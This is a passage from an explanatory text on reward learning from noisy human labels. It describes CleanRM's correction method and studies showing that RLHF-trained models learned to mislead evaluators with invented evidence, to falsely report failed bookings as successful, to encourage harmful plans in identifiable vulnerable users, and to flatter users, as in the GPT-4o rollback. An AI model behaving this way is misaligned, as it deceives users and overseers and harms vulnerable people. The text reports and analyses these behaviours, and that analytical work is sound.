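Suppose clean labels show that 20% of one kind of answer are good, but users marked 60% "right". If users never reject good answers, the other 40 percentage points come from the 80% of answers that are bad, so users marked half of the bad answers "right" (p = 0.5). The correction keeps each "right" at 1 and changes each "wrong" to −1. The average corrected label is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the share of good answers in the clean labels.

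CleanRM uses a small neural network to estimate the error rates p and q for every answer. It corrects the noisy labels with these estimates, then calculates how much the corrected data would have to change to match the clean data. The change counts as larger if two matched answers have different labels or if a language model represents them very differently. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total change, a technique called *optimal transport*. The reward model then learns from a loss that uses the estimated error rates and, if they are correct, equals the loss on clean labels on average.

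The researchers tested CleanRM on three public datasets, whose ratings they converted to right-or-wrong labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a different probability for each answer. The table shows R² on clean test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
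|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain disappeared when CleanRM used a single error rate for all answers, so modelling how errors vary mattered. Some rival methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on all three datasets. The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models. On HarmBench, a safety test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 without any correction.

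CleanRM can't correct an error that a teacher makes every time. Its formula requires p(x) and q(x) to add up to less than 1 for every answer. If a teacher rejects every good answer of a certain kind, q is 1 for those answers and the formula doesn't apply. Correct labels for them have to come from the clean set. The flipped labels in the tests were artificial, so the results don't show how well CleanRM corrects the mistakes people actually make.

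The method also depends on the clean labels being correct. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from expert audits or from repeated human labelling of the same answers. If the annotators share a misconception, repeated labelling would leave it in the "clean" set.

### Letting the crowd guide only exploration

Torne and colleagues (2023) limit what a mistaken judgement can affect. Crowdsourced annotators choose which of two situations the robot has reached seems closer to its goal. The system uses these choices only to decide where the robot explores next. The policy itself learns from the robot's own record of which actions led to which situations.

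If people choose the wrong situation, the robot may waste time exploring a useless area. It still learns correctly how to get there, because the record shows what its actions did. A learner that treats people's judgements as rewards would instead learn to prefer the useless area.

A shared misconception can still cause long delays. If everyone believes that the only open corridor is a dead end, their choices will keep sending the robot elsewhere. The robot must also be able to recognise when it has reached its goal, so the approach suits moving an object to a particular place better than writing a helpful answer.

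### Errors that training seeks out

The labeling mistakes discussed so far existed before the learner began training. Training can also make mistakes more common, because it rewards the learner for whatever the teacher wrongly approves of.

Suppose a language model attempts a hard problem many times. One answer in 1,000 is correct, and one in 50 is wrong but convincing. The teacher approves both kinds and rejects everything else. The teacher mislabels only 2% of all answers, yet about 95% of the approved answers are wrong. If training leads the model to write only approved answers, with the two kinds in the same ratio as before, the teacher's error rate will rise to about 95%, although the teacher's judgement hasn't changed.

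The consistency C therefore isn't a fixed property of the teacher. It also depends on what the learner produces, and training changes that.

#### Convincing answers that are no better

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators. One language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, so they could check the evaluators' verdicts before and after reinforcement learning.

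For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on users' choices between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was an automated check that passed any program that succeeded on the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this check because people in a trial had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

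Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Each task had 250 questions. The false-positive rates below cover the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
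|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False-positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False-positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward model, the evaluators' final consistency was 0.415, making them less accurate than random guessing.

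The evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. A few gullible people can't explain the result either, because between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained.

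After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to recognise. Their arguments were more consistent and sometimes cited invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, but failed other tests in the full set.

Models trained instead on true correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

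Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method had been almost perfect at finding flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce, but it did little better than chance on the models from this experiment. They call for more work on helping evaluators, for example by having other models write tests or criticise answers, but note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

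#### Training on approval from users

Paid evaluators at least try to judge whether an answer is correct, but users may press thumbs-up because an answer pleases them or because they can't see that something has gone wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from such reactions.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The model went through repeated rounds of KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In one setting, the simulated users wanted support for harmful plans and rewarded the model for giving it. In another, the users asked for help with a booking, but the booking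 tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Two more settings covered advice about risky choices and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme. The model learned to encourage harmful plans, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree strongly with users' political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

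At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the experiment in the setting where users sought support for harmful plans, but made only 2% of the users vulnerable. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their background information and treated them differently, while giving the other 98% appropriate answers.

If everyone else labelled perfectly, the overall consistency here would be about 0.98. But the errors all concern people the model can identify, so the correct labels from everyone else don't cancel them out. An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated this way.

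Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Scores on benchmarks for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often barely changed after training. In the experiment with 2% vulnerable users, the scores did not differ from the original model's. These benchmarks use other questions and contain few, if any, of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

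Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training as one of two countermeasures. This data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the model sometimes learned harmful behaviour that the filter missed. In the booking task, it stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking. The filter was a second source of information, as Everitt and colleagues recommend, but it also made systematic errors.

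All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such feedback, not how common it is.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

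OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

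The account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the effects of the other changes, so it is weaker evidence about labels than a controlled experiment. It does match Han and colleagues' finding that giving more weight to predicted Love reactions increased how often users of Meta's chatbot gave them but made the answers less helpful.

OpenAI's checks before release had partly relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. In a small user trial, OpenAI looked at measures such as thumbs-up rates, choices between answers and usage, and users seemed to like the new model. If people approve of flattery, such a trial will favour a model that has learned to flatter. The results of OpenAI's other standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

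Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts were a second source of information, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. Measuring long-term satisfaction would reveal advice that users come to regret, but not mistakes they never discover.

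### Repairing a written reward

A learner exploits a flawed written reward just as readily, as the boat race showed. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programming reward was also a written rule. It ran only two tests, and the model learned to satisfy it without writing more correct programs.

Anyone can find the flaw in that rule by reading the two tests and seeing what they leave out. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, so an engineer could easily fix the rule by requiring a program to pass all of them, then rescore every stored program without asking people to judge any of them again.

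A set of labels can't be corrected by editing a rule, as a hand-built reward function can. Suppose a company has stored 10,000 labels and discovers that its teachers had been approving convincing mistakes. At ten minutes per label, the limit in the programming test, relabelling everything would take almost 1,700 hours. The teachers would also have to learn to recognise the mistakes first, or the new labels would contain the same errors.

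The repair takes less work if the company can describe the pattern. If users can't see whether a booking succeeded, for instance, an engineer can discard every label on bookings and write a program that checks the booking system instead. This works only where a program can determine the outcome.

Being able to read a written rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice its flaws, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.
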